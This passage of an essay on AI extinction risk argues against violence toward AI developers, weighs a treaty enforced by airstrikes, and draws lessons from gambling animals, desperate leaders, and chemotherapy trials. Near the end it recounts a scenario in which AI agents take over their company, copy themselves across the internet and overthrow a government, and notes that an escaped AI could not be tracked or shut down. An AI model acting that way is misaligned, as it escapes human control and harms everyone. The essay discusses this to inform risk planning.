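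There are good reasons not to apply the figures directly to AI. The campaigns wanted a new government or a new country, whereas opponents of AI want an existing government to pass a law and sign a treaty. The difference in success rates may also partly reflect the strength of the opponents, if people turn to violence mostly when peaceful methods look hopeless. Suppose campaigns succeed 60 percent of the time against weak opponents and 15 percent against strong ones, whatever their methods. If 84 percent of the nonviolent campaigns but only 24 percent of the violent ones had weak opponents, their success rates would still be 53 and 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to rule this out by comparing campaigns against similar regimes, and the nonviolent ones still did better, though no such comparison can capture everything that made people choose one method over another.

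Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. In the original study, violence had the better record only for secession campaigns, where four of 41 violent attempts succeeded and no nonviolent attempt did.

Evidence about protests is closer to the AI case. A commenter who had reviewed the research was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 percent confident that violent ones don't, but only 40 percent confident that violent ones backfire. The studies were too coarse to show what happens when a mostly peaceful movement has a violent fringe. Critics replied that successful violent groups can intimidate people into not calling them violent, and that few academics would want to publish a paper in favour of violent protest.

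Commenters offered revolutions as counterexamples. The American revolutionaries took up arms and founded a country that became a superpower, and the Bolsheviks took power. Successful revolutionaries also tend to hide or justify their violence afterwards, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

Others answered that Yudkowsky had limited his claim to states with functioning police, which excludes Russia in 1917. They added that most recent civil wars began when governments fired on peaceful protesters. The American colonists had no representation in Parliament and had been fighting British troops for over a year when they declared independence in July 1776. The commenter who had raised the examples gave the strongest reply, which was that violent uprisings give power to whoever is best at violence, and those people may have quite different aims from the movement's. A revolution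 can replace a government this way, but the new rulers would have every reason to build powerful AI themselves.

The same commenter mentioned the Weathermen, an American group that bombed buildings in the 1970s, because some former members later held comfortable university posts. But as another commenter replied, the question is whether the bombings advanced the group's aims.

A more awkward example is the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in 2024. A commenter argued that it had sparked a worldwide conversation about health insurance and won the killer some public sympathy. Violence can attract attention, but the danger from AI already gets a great deal of it. Campaigners instead need politicians and company staff to trust them enough to make an agreement.

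### Whether believing in doom implies violence

Some critics say that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would already have turned to violence. Since most people who say they expect this are peaceful, the critics conclude either that they don't believe it or that the belief is too dangerous to spread.

Yudkowsky answers that the first conclusion misunderstands how people act on fear. In 1945 many people thought nuclear weapons would eventually destroy their cities if every country acquired them. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they believed this, because that would not have prevented nuclear war. They spent decades building an international system to limit the spread of the weapons, and both superpowers supported it although they hated each other.

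The second conclusion confuses whether a forecast of extinction is true, which depends on facts about AI, with whether someone might misuse it. If the forecast could be correct, keeping quiet about it also does harm, because people can't organise against a danger they aren't allowed to discuss.

If warning that AI could cause human extinction amounted to incitement, the leaders of the companies building it would be guilty of it too. According to Platformer, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

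A frightening belief that spreads widely will reach some people who are violent or seriously ill. If a million people came to expect extinction and each had an independent one in a million chance of attacking someone, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one attack. A single attack is therefore poor evidence of what the other 999,999 think, and their leaders can't guarantee peace, however sincerely they ask for it. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have a duty to ask for peace, and wrote that he wants Altman to have no fear of "fire in the night".

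He also warned young readers that some supporters of faster AI development were taunting them for not being violent. He reasoned that people who taunt an opponent into fighting expect to benefit from the fight. This is often true, but some people taunt only to suggest that their opponents are insincere. One of the posts he quoted turned out to be a joke that made the same point as his essay.

Platformer argues that blocking peaceful remedies is the greater danger. People who think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence, and Altman himself wrote that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies. But OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. Lobbying is legal, but a company that wants frightened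 people to rely on democracy has a strong interest in letting democratic efforts to restrain AI companies succeed.

### A treaty backed by air strikes

Yudkowsky's treaty would also rely on force. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, he wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large AI training runs. Opponents have often described this as a call to bomb or even nuke data centres. He rejects both descriptions because he meant a conventional strike by states to enforce an existing ban after diplomacy had failed. In a podcast that year, he had also imagined the United States and China agreeing to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of chips, but he soon withdrew the remark.

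His hardest example is North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear weapons. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the great powers sincerely warn it that they were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would answer with a nuclear attack, since it would not survive the response, but he would want the strike to go ahead despite that risk.

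He insists on plain warnings because he thinks vague ones start wars. On one account, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness. A commenter objected that Hitler's foreign minister had misled him by having the London embassy send translations from pro-appeasement newspapers. Either way, a threat prevents war only if the other side hears and believes it.

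Whether a strike is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the data centre is. Suppose a strike has a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, or 20 million deaths on average. With 8 billion people alive, the strike saves more lives than it takes, on average, only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks the data centre has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would strike, but someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent would not. If the country could quickly rebuild in secret, so that the strike removed only a tenth of the danger, the risk of extinction from the data centre would have to be at least 2.5 percent to justify the strike.

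Those are the odds for one strike. Ten strikes, each with an independent 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, together carry an 18 percent chance. A ban might have to last for decades, so a treaty that needed frequent strikes would be extremely dangerous. The strongest argument for threatening force is that a believable threat would seldom have to be carried out.

Strikes on data centres are hard to justify under just-war theory, because a country that builds one has not attacked anyone. Walzer writes that people are uneasy about preventive war because they want to wait until they are threatened, since "only then can we rightly fight". Yudkowsky would say that an unmonitored data centre is itself the threat. This is a reasonable reply if the danger is as great as he believes, but governments have been badly wrong about what other countries were building, as the United States was about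 Iraq's weapons in 2003.

Countries that sign a treaty can agree in advance to inspections and penalties, but the treaty doesn't bind a country that never signed. The United Nations Charter generally allows force against that country only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, so a strike could still be unlawful even if the treaty called it lawful. The United States, China and Russia can each veto that approval. They are also much harder to threaten than North Korea, and the United States and China are the countries most likely to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a ban that applies uniformly, which it wouldn't if only weak countries had reason to fear it. The strongest countries would therefore have to restrain themselves and let others check that they had.

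Some commenters doubted that governments would restrict AI. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI makes a lot of money, and governments have usually restricted dangerous technologies only after seeing the harm. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty banning chemical weapons followed the gassing of Halabja in 1988. Yudkowsky points out that many people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons, yet most countries still have none, without a world dictatorship.

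## How animals, leaders and patients gamble when they expect to lose

Biologists, political scientists and doctors have studied what animals and people do when they expect to lose, and some have measured whether gambling helps.

### Hungry animals

A small bird in winter has to eat enough by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it needs 10 more seeds and has time to visit one of two feeding places. One always has 8 seeds, and the other is equally likely to have 4 or 12. The bird will starve if it chooses the first place, but has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the second. If it needs only 6 seeds, the first place is safe and the second kills it half the time. The general principle, called the energy budget rule, is that an animal should avoid variable food when it expects to get enough and seek it when it doesn't.

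The biologist Thomas Caraco and his colleagues found this pattern in 1980 in yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of small sparrow. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the birds chose between a feeder with a fixed number of seeds and one where the number varied around the same average. They preferred the fixed feeder when they had energy to spare and the variable one when they were running short. *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions*, a study of hummingbirds, describes two follow-ups. In 1981 Caraco found that dark-eyed juncos made the same switch, and had no preference when they took in about as much energy as they used. In 1990 his team found that yellow-eyed juncos gambled in the cold, when they need more energy, and played safe when it was warmer.

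Later experiments gave the rule much less support. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) reviewed 59 studies and found that animals mostly preferred the fixed option when the amount of food varied. The choice depended on the animal's energy budget in only some studies. When the delay before the food varied instead, animals always preferred the variable option, which suggests that hunger often doesn't determine the choice.

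Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, found nearly the reverse of what the energy budget rule predicts. Their mice could press one lever for a small, certain drop of sugar water, or another for a drop eight times as large that came one time in eight. Well-fed mice used both levers equally. Mice deprived of food or water strongly preferred the certain drop, though the preference faded over an hour as they drank. Leblond and colleagues conclude that this falsifies the rule. That is too strong, because the rule is about animals that will die if they play safe, and a hungry laboratory mouse may be in no such danger. But the experiment does show that deprivation alone doesn't necessarily make an animal prefer risk.

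The ants that De Agrò and colleagues tested may have been cautious simply because of how they perceive sweetness, not because they risked starving. After four days without food, the ants learned that one scent meant a moderately sweet drop and another meant a drop that was either very sweet or barely sweet, with the same average sweetness. Of 64 ants, 58 chose the steady scent. When the experimenters made the variable option 45 percent richer on average, 48 of 64 ants still chose the steady one. Animals often perceive quantities roughly logarithmically, so a fall from 5 to 1 seems larger than a rise from 5 to 9. Once the experimenters balanced the options on a logarithmic scale, the ants had no clear preference.

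*A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* (Andrews, Nettle and colleagues, 2018) found that, among 26 birds, those that aged faster gambled less. The study measured biological ageing by how much the protective caps on the young birds' chromosomes had shortened. The opposite result might be expected, because an animal with less life ahead of it has less to lose. Birds that lost more weight during the experiment also gambled less, contrary to the energy budget rule.

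A recent experiment on lizards does support the rule. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) repeatedly gave 46 lizards a choice between a steady dish of two mealworms and a variable dish with an even chance of four or none. Lizards that could eat every day chose the steady dish about 58 percent of the time, while lizards that had fasted for 48 hours chose the variable dish about 57 percent of the time. The variable dish provided no more food on average. The fasting lizards' weight changes also varied more, with some lizards doing much worse than others.

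Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015) argue in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* that the rule should hold only for animals near the threshold of survival, a revision that fits the mixed evidence better. A bird that needs 40 seeds will die whether it finds 4, 8 or 12, so natural selection can't favour either the safe or the risky option. Very hungry animals should therefore be indifferent to risk, and so should very well-fed ones. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (Garcia and Wikenheiser, 2025), rats avoided risk when food was plentiful and became indifferent when it was scarce, but there were only four rats and none was allowed to come close to starving.

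The revision matters for the argument from desperation because it distinguishes a bad position from an almost hopeless one. The same distinction appears on the success curve, where a gamble that helps an actor at −5 does very little for one at −7.

### People close to the edge

Some studies find that poor people avoid risk, and others find that they seek it. The desperation threshold model, by Benoît de Courson, Willem Frankenhuis and Daniel Nettle, explains how both could be true. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, which presents an earlier version, traces the idea to the starvation threshold in studies of animals.

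The model assumes that people have basic needs that can't be partly met. Someone who owes €700 in rent and has €500 gains little from another €50, because the landlord can still evict them. The euro that completes the rent is worth a great deal, and the euros after it are worth less. A tenant with €750 should therefore be very careful, while a tenant with €500 may sensibly take a bad bet that could bring in the missing €200. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) uses the model to connect poverty with questions about inequality, crime and the welfare state.

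De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, tested this on 472 adults in Britain and France who answered up to twelve monthly surveys. Each survey included seven imaginary choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum, which rose from €100 to €700. Anyone who took five or more gambles turned down at least one certain sum of €500 or more for a bet worth €400 on average. The researchers measured poverty by comparing people's income with their unavoidable bills, and separately by asking how likely they thought they were to become destitute or lose their home or job.

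| Answers from | Refused every gamble | Took five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.4% | 6% |
| Poorest 5%, by income and bills | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Poorest 5%, by their own account | 23.7% | 12% |

Both extreme caution and extreme risk-taking were more common among the poorest, although the rise from 6 to 8.4 percent could be chance. The model also predicts a V shape, in which people take fewer risks as they get poorer and then, below some point, take more. De Courson and colleagues found a clear V only when they used people's own accounts of their situation and fitted two straight lines to the data. A smooth curve didn't fit significantly better than a single straight line. Only about 4 percent of the answers fell below the turning point. The reasoning could also be circular, because a person who is panicking for some other reason might both expect destitution and be readier to gamble.

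Even among the poorest, people who refused every gamble far outnumbered those who gambled boldly. Interviews suggest similar caution. *Living on the Edge* (Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people with very low incomes in France. Most of those just above the threshold put safety first. Cheating and stealing appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship where the person had no outside support. People in trouble usually turned to family, friends or institutions first.

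Desperation can also damage the trust that people need in order to recover. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* describes laboratory games in which players who fell below a threshold began to steal from one another, which reduced trust and destroyed cooperation. The players stood to lose only a small cash bonus, so the games are weak evidence about real poverty.

### Leaders who gamble to keep office

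A leader who is losing a war can have good personal reasons to gamble even when the gamble is bad for the country. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, a phrase economists use for insolvent banks that make very risky loans because somebody else will bear most of the losses. George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in 1994.

In their account, citizens know less than the leader about a war's prospects. They can't tell whether fighting on is sensible, so they judge the leader by the result and remove one who loses. A leader who makes peace on losing terms will therefore lose office. Fighting on offers some chance of a victory that would keep the leader in office. If it leads to a worse defeat, the leader loses little more, because citizens can remove a leader only once.

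Suppose a country would lose one province if it made peace now. If it fights on, it has a 20 percent chance of saving the province and an 80 percent chance of losing five, for an average loss of four. But fighting on raises the leader's chance of staying in office from zero to 20 percent. The leader's calculation changes if a total defeat would mean execution, while a moderate one would only mean retirement.

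Goemans and Fey (2008) show in *Risky but Rational* that a leader can have reason to gamble this way even if citizens know everything the leader knows, because citizens can't credibly promise to keep a leader who accepts a sensible but disappointing peace. Suppose a leader needs the support of more than half of 200 people, and each would give it with probability 0.4 if the war ended as expected. The chance of a majority is then well under 1 percent. A gamble that is equally likely to raise each person's probability of support to 0.5 or lower it to 0.3 gives the leader nearly a one in four chance of staying in power.

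Their example is Germany in January 1917. Its leaders expected to lose a long war. They also feared that a peace without gains would bring revolution, because they refused to share power with the working class and had planned to reward people's sacrifices with conquered land and money from the enemy. British leaders were willing to give more people the vote, so they had less to fear from a disappointing result.

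Germany's gamble was unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries. It might force Britain to negotiate, but it would probably also bring the United States into the war. When the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked what position he expected to be in by autumn if Germany didn't use its submarines. They were relying on premise 1, that the present course was hopeless, and gave him no reason to think the submarines would work. The United States entered the war in April 1917. Germany lost, and its monarchy fell in November 1918.

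British leaders knew the submarines were a threat and still offered terms that Germany's rulers were bound to refuse. In the model, a stronger side offers enough to prevent the gamble only when the war matters more to its own leader's supporters than to the weaker leader's supporters. Goemans and Fey deliberately chose a case in which a gamble may have changed history, so it can't show how often such gambles fail.

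Generals can face similar incentives. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, argue that commanders who expect severe punishment for failure stop using their expertise. If the ruler thinks highly of a general, he avoids decisive battles even when conditions favour an attack. A general whom the ruler blames for past defeats attacks even when conditions are bad, because only an immediate victory will help him. Each new defeat makes the ruler more suspicious, so the first setback can grow into a disaster.

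### Japan in 1941

By the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years. After its troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States, Britain and the Dutch cut off its oil. The American government wanted Japan to leave China.

*The Iron Dice* (Tierney, 2024) collects several examples of Japanese officials describing their position in ways that made a gamble seem unavoidable. The navy's chief of staff compared Japan to a gravely ill patient whom only an extremely dangerous operation could save. Another official compared Japan to a fish in a pond that was slowly being drained. Hideki Tojo, the war minister, said that a man might sometimes have to jump with his eyes closed from the veranda of Kiyomizu Temple into the ravine below.

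All of these comparisons leave out the possibility of retreat. Unlike a patient with an illness, Japan could have chosen to give up its war in China. That would have humiliated the country and lost it its conquests, and its leaders would have had to admit that four years of war had achieved nothing. They also had reason to fear for their lives, because radical imperialists had assassinated politicians during an attempted coup in 1936. The navy opposed war with the United States but wouldn't openly challenge those who wanted it.

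That autumn, a Japanese report put the country's war production at a tenth of America's. The army didn't dispute the figure but ordered every copy of the report destroyed. On 6 December, Japanese diplomats in Washington cabled that the Americans might still accept a deal. Tokyo ignored the message and attacked Pearl Harbor the next day.

About three million Japanese died in the wars of 1937 to 1945, most of them after Pearl Harbor. Japan lost its empire anyway, and Tojo was hanged in 1948. Within a few decades the country was among the richest in the world without one. Its leaders had treated the loss of their conquests as the death of the nation, so they greatly underestimated how much harm a failed gamble could do. Premise 3 of the argument from desperation, that little is lost if the gamble fails, was false for Japan, though it may have seemed true to its leaders.

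It is less clear whether this was gambling for resurrection in the strict sense. Goemans and Fey suggest that their mechanism could explain the attack, but they don't test the idea. Japan was run by rival factions, not by one leader protecting one office, and Tierney thinks its officials strayed far from rational calculation. The destruction of the report fits both explanations, since it could be the work of people who had stopped weighing evidence or of people who had decided that war suited them and wanted to hide the odds from their rivals.

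### Why losing leaders become fatalistic

Tierney defines fatalism as the belief that one has little or no capacity to direct events. This belief can be accurate, for instance if an asteroid is about to strike the Earth. But he argues that leaders often become fatalistic because it spares them from feeling responsible for something terrible. They take credit for good outcomes and blame bad ones on enemies, history or God. Saddam Hussein called himself "the engineer of the Revolution" early in his rule, but after his costly invasion of Kuwait he told his generals that God had wanted the war.

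Tierney expects fatalism to be strongest when the disaster looks close and the leader is a dictator. A dictator who controls the whole state can't easily blame others within it without looking weak, and has few critics to point out mistakes.

Fatalistic leaders tend to stop looking for information and to dismiss people who disagree. They think only the enemy has a choice. Some become passive, like the Taliban's leader Mullah Omar, who failed to plan a coherent defence against the American invasion in 2001 because he thought he could only depend on God. Others start wars. If war is bound to come, leaders can only choose when to fight, and those whose country is growing weaker will want to fight soon. Japan's naval chief of staff reasoned this way in 1941, as did German generals in 1914.

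People can be energetic and inventive in planning an action after they have stopped asking whether to take it. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto opposed war with the United States, but he planned the attack on Pearl Harbor with great care. His staff studied a British raid on the Italian fleet and fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins so they would work in the shallow harbour. Nobody examined the decision to go to war as thoroughly. A careful plan is therefore poor evidence that anyone has looked hard for an alternative.

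Tierney found much less fatalism in Britain in 1914 and in the United States in 1941, when President Roosevelt was still proposing ways to avoid war, including a six-month truce. But the study covers only four countries, and Tierney presents it as a first check on the theory. Leaders who chose war for other reasons might also come to sincerely believe they had no choice, so fatalism could be a result of the decision rather than its cause.

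Premise 2, that no ordinary action would change much, may be true. But accepting it also frees people from having to look for ordinary actions, so the belief can be comforting even when it is false.

### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

Doctors have a lot of experience with desperate measures, and they can compare patients who took the gamble with similar patients who didn't. In the 1980s and 1990s, they gave many women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of the women's own bone marrow.

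The reasoning was plausible. In laboratory experiments, larger doses of chemotherapy killed more cancer cells. Such doses would normally kill a patient by destroying her bone marrow, which makes blood cells, but doctors could remove some of the marrow before treatment and put it back afterward. Standard treatment rarely cured women whose cancer had spread to other organs, so they seemed to have little to lose.

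In an early study published in 1993, the oncologist William Peters and his colleagues reported on 85 women whose cancer had spread to at least ten lymph nodes. After two and a half years, 72 percent were alive and free of cancer, compared with 38 to 52 percent of similar women in earlier studies of standard chemotherapy. The treatment had killed 12 percent of the 85.

There was no control group, and doctors chose women who were fit enough to survive a transplant and whose scans showed no further spread. In 1997 researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center looked back at women with metastatic breast cancer who had all received standard chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for a transplant lived for a median of 30 months, and the others for 17. Choosing healthier patients could therefore make a useless treatment look very good.

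Many patients and doctors didn't want to wait for better evidence. Nelene Fox's American insurer refused to pay for her transplant. Her family sued after she died, and in 1993 a jury awarded them $89 million. More insurers then began to pay. Women who could get the transplant outside a trial had little reason to join one that might assign them to standard treatment, so the trials took years to fill. The oncologist Siddhartha Mukherjee estimates in *The Emperor of All Maladies* that about 40,000 women worldwide had the treatment in the 1990s.

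The randomised trials found little or no benefit. In one American trial, published in 2000, doctors randomly assigned 199 women with metastatic cancer to a transplant or standard-dose chemotherapy. After three years, 32 percent of the transplant group and 38 percent of the standard-dose group were alive, a difference that could easily be chance. A larger trial, led by Peters, compared the transplant with a lower dose of the same drugs in 785 women with cancer in many lymph nodes. After five years, 71 percent of each group were alive. The high-dose treatment had killed 33 women and the lower dose none. A South African researcher, Werner Bezwoda, had reported striking success, but investigators found that he had falsified his results.

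A 2011 analysis of 15 trials with 6,210 women, all with earlier-stage cancer, found that high doses delayed relapse but didn't significantly lengthen life. The idea had some biological basis, but the treatment didn't give patients what they wanted from it. If it killed 5 percent of the 40,000 women who had it, about 2,000 died of a treatment no better than the ordinary one. They had more to lose than it seemed, because many would otherwise have lived two years or longer.

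A woman who chose the transplant in 1993 wasn't foolish, given what her doctors told her. The larger mistake was letting so many women have it outside trials, which delayed evidence that would have helped later patients.

### Rules for unproven treatments

During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 in West Africa, the disease killed a large share of its victims and doctors had no proven treatment. A panel of the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that it was ethical to offer untested ones under certain conditions. The WHO set these out in *Guidance for Managing Ethical Issues in Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016). Doctors may give an unproven treatment outside a trial if:

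- no proven treatment exists;
- they can't start a clinical trial immediately;
- laboratory or animal studies suggest that the treatment may be safe and effective, and a qualified scientific committee thinks the likely benefits outweigh the risks;
- the country's authorities and an ethics committee approve;
- they have the resources to keep the risks low;
- the patient gives informed consent;
- they monitor the results and share them quickly.

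Under these rules, desperation is a reason to consider an unusual treatment, but someone other than the patient and the inventor must agree it is worth trying. Most of the breast cancer transplants would have failed the second condition, because hospitals were able to run trials. The WHO also says emergency use must not delay research.

During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, doctors began giving patients several experimental drugs under emergency rules. Within months they started a randomised trial of four of them in 681 patients. One of the drugs, ZMapp, had seemed the most promising in 2014. Half the patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with about 35 percent of those who received either of the two best drugs. Without the trial, doctors might have gone on using ZMapp for years.

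### One trial and no survivors

These cases are less useful guides when everyone's survival is at stake. When juncos gamble sensibly, it is probably because, over many generations, birds that chose badly died and others bred. The birds in the experiments could also visit each feeder repeatedly and learn what it offered. Humanity has had no such practice with extinction, and no one would survive an extinction to learn from it.

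People who can't pay the rent usually know roughly how much they are short, and most can ask someone for help. Humanity as a whole has nobody to ask, but a single government or engineer who despairs can ask others. Wolff and colleagues' interviews suggest that people take drastic measures mainly when they think they are alone.

A leader's interests differ less from the country's when failure would kill the leader too, but they still differ. Suppose a vaccine company facing bankruptcy during a pandemic could release an untested vaccine that spreads from person to person, with a 30 percent chance of saving the company and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The owners might accept that risk to their own lives to avoid bankruptcy, but they would also be imposing it on 8 billion other people, which amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

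Medicine is the most useful comparison because it has rules for acting without good evidence, and several of them apply to a desperate plan to prevent extinction. A government can ask independent experts to review the plan, test parts of it on a small scale and check that nothing better is available. But it can't get informed consent from everyone the plan puts at risk, and it can't share the results if the plan kills everyone.

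Success would also be hard to learn from. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of survival, and a scheme lowers it to 40 percent. If humanity survives, people will remember that they tried the scheme and lived. Doctors who saw patients alive after a transplant were in the same position until the trials let them compare those patients with others. People who survived a threat to all humanity would have no other world to compare with theirs, so they might try the scheme again the next time.

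## Choosing actions when there is no plan

Someone without a plan can look for one, slow the danger down, prepare for a crisis or a piece of luck, and stay healthy and skilled enough to make use of either. People who accept premise 2 of the argument from desperation, that no known ordinary action changes much, can overlook these options and think they must either carry on as before or take a wild gamble.

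### Two principles for emergencies

Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) offers two principles for people who put their normal lives on hold because they consider AI an emergency. Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills.

Her first principle is that the time-scale matters. People can get more done for a while by skipping meals, sleep and exercise, running up debts or calling in favours, which she describes as borrowing from the future. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to work through the night, but someone with a year should sleep.

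Suppose an engineer who normally works 40 hours a week can work 80 for three months, but is then so exhausted that she manages only 10 a week for the following year. The sprint adds 520 hours, and she then loses 30 a week to exhaustion. She gets more done by sprinting only if the danger arrives within about 30 weeks of when she starts.

The second principle is that sacrificing general abilities makes more sense the better people know what would help. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what she needs, so working long hours at a mind-numbing job for a while may be worth it. Someone who doesn't know what would help should keep her general abilities, because they are more likely to be useful than whatever she would get by sacrificing them.

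Suppose a researcher has a 10 percent chance of being useful however the danger develops. If she drops her other work to specialise in one approach, her chance rises to 50 percent if that approach turns out to matter and falls to 4 percent if it doesn't. Specialising improves her overall chance if she is more than 13 percent confident that the approach will matter. Someone with a good plan could easily be that confident, but someone choosing among twenty guesses would find it hard to be.

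Salamon bases her advice less on timing than on her view that nobody understands well how to make AI safe. She wouldn't be surprised if the most dangerous period came in a couple of years or in more than thirty. She therefore recommends doing the obvious safety work without burning out, and building abilities that would help in many situations. Her list includes honesty that other people can rely on, scientific and engineering skill, practice at finishing projects in groups, deep friendships, and skill in machine learning, although she admits this last one conflicts with wanting AI to advance slowly.

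She also draws a distinction between borrowing from the future and waking up to what matters. Someone who has woken up might exercise more, study new subjects and settle old quarrels, while someone who is borrowing might live on stimulants and have no time to read a textbook. One reader admitted to liking emergencies because every move seems forced and there is nothing to weigh up. Tierney's fatalistic leaders found the same relief in believing they had no choice.

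Salamon's evidence is mostly her observations of people she knows, and she calls some of her opinions hard to justify. The least certain of these is that people shouldn't postpone having families because of AI. Some borrowing is also less harmful than other borrowing. According to Gioino, Soares went a decade without saving for retirement. That will hurt Soares if he is wrong about the future, but it doesn't make him any worse at his job now.

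### If only months remain

The main objection to keeping up general abilities is that there may be no time to use them, and it is much stronger now than it was in 2022. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and many people shortened their forecasts. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

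Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, recounts a scenario from Christiano, who used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In Christiano's scenario, a swarm of AI agents takes over the company it operates in, copies itself to computers across the internet and eventually overthrows the government. Christiano stresses that the timing is highly uncertain.

The case for burning out is weak even if the deadline is 6 to 12 months away. After six months the exhausted engineer is 130 hours ahead, but after a year she is 650 hours behind. If the danger is ten years away, she ends up 1,040 hours behind, so she should sprint only if she is about 89 percent confident in the six-month deadline. Few forecasts justify that much confidence. Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but they would have been only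 moderately surprised if it took two decades.

A short deadline has more effect on which projects are worth doing. Training a student for five years achieves nothing if the danger arrives next summer. Jurkovic recommends that independent technical researchers measure AI progress, track how companies use their computing power and investigate incidents, because a pause would depend on this work. This is consistent with Salamon's second principle, since Jurkovic has a specific plan and some reason to believe in it. But a hundred people don't all have to plan for the same date. Most could work on what would help within a year while the rest trained students. Having a few people teach would do little harm if the danger is close, and could be essential if it isn't.

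People can also decide in advance when to reconsider. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposes that people focused on doom pause and rethink if the situation in 2028 still feels basically as it did in June 2025. He compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's instruction to sell if a price falls too far. He suspects that people can feel for decades that disaster is imminent. Late 2026 already feels very different from June 2025, so his condition will probably not be met. The method is still good, because people who name the evidence beforehand can't explain it away as easily afterwards.

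### What delay buys

Postponing a disaster is valuable even if nobody uses the time to look for a solution. If extinction is certain, a year's delay gives 8 billion people another year of life each. If survival would give them another 40 years on average, that delay is worth as much to them as raising their chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points. For someone who also values the lives of many future generations, the extra year is worth much less than that increase in the chance of survival, and the main benefit of delay is more time to find a solution.

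Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open. Suppose a lethal danger will arrive in five years, and the only known response is a gamble that has a 10 percent chance of working and kills everyone if it fails. Each year of research has a 10 percent chance of finding a better plan, which would work 60 percent of the time. If a government gambles at once, humanity has a 10 percent chance of survival. If it searches for four years and gambles only if it finds nothing, the chance is 27 percent.

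This depends on whether the gamble will still be available later. If it is available only now, searching gives a 21 percent chance of survival, which is still better than gambling. But if each year of research has only a 1 percent chance of finding the better plan, searching gives 2.4 percent, and the gamble is better. People who propose a desperate measure often say it won't be available later, so that claim is worth checking.

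In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, applies similar reasoning to AI. He doubts that a complete and indefinite pause is feasible or even desirable, but argues that one extra year, taken just as AIs become able to improve themselves, could greatly reduce the danger with little downside. It would be even better if advances that might otherwise take 3 to 12 months were spread over ten years. Whether companies or governments could slow down together is a separate difficulty.

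### Preparing for a crisis or an opening

A crisis can make people willing to accept measures they had refused before, but that willingness may fade before anyone can write a good law. Jurkovic recommends lobbying Washington only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack occurs in the next six months. Such a campaign would need to have its proposals ready before the incident.

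Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of such a crisis, and preparation raises the chance that the government picks a useful response from 10 to 40 percent. If a useful response raises humanity's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, preparing adds 1.2 points overall. If the crisis never comes, the campaigners have lost only the time they spent.

People who agree about the danger can still find it hard to choose a response. Some campaigners think that limiting the release of AI systems while companies keep training them would be harmful, because outsiders would no longer see what the systems can do. Others reply that companies with less to sell would attract less investment and so advance more slowly. They would do better to settle this disagreement before a disaster than in the week after one.

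Todd recommends agreeing on "red lines", dangerous behaviours or abilities that would trigger a planned response, such as switching a model off. He warns that without them, people get used to abilities that would have alarmed them two years earlier. He also wants governments to have an off-switch. If an AI escaped onto the internet today, nobody could track all the computers it was using or shut them down quickly, but engineers could design chips that allow both.

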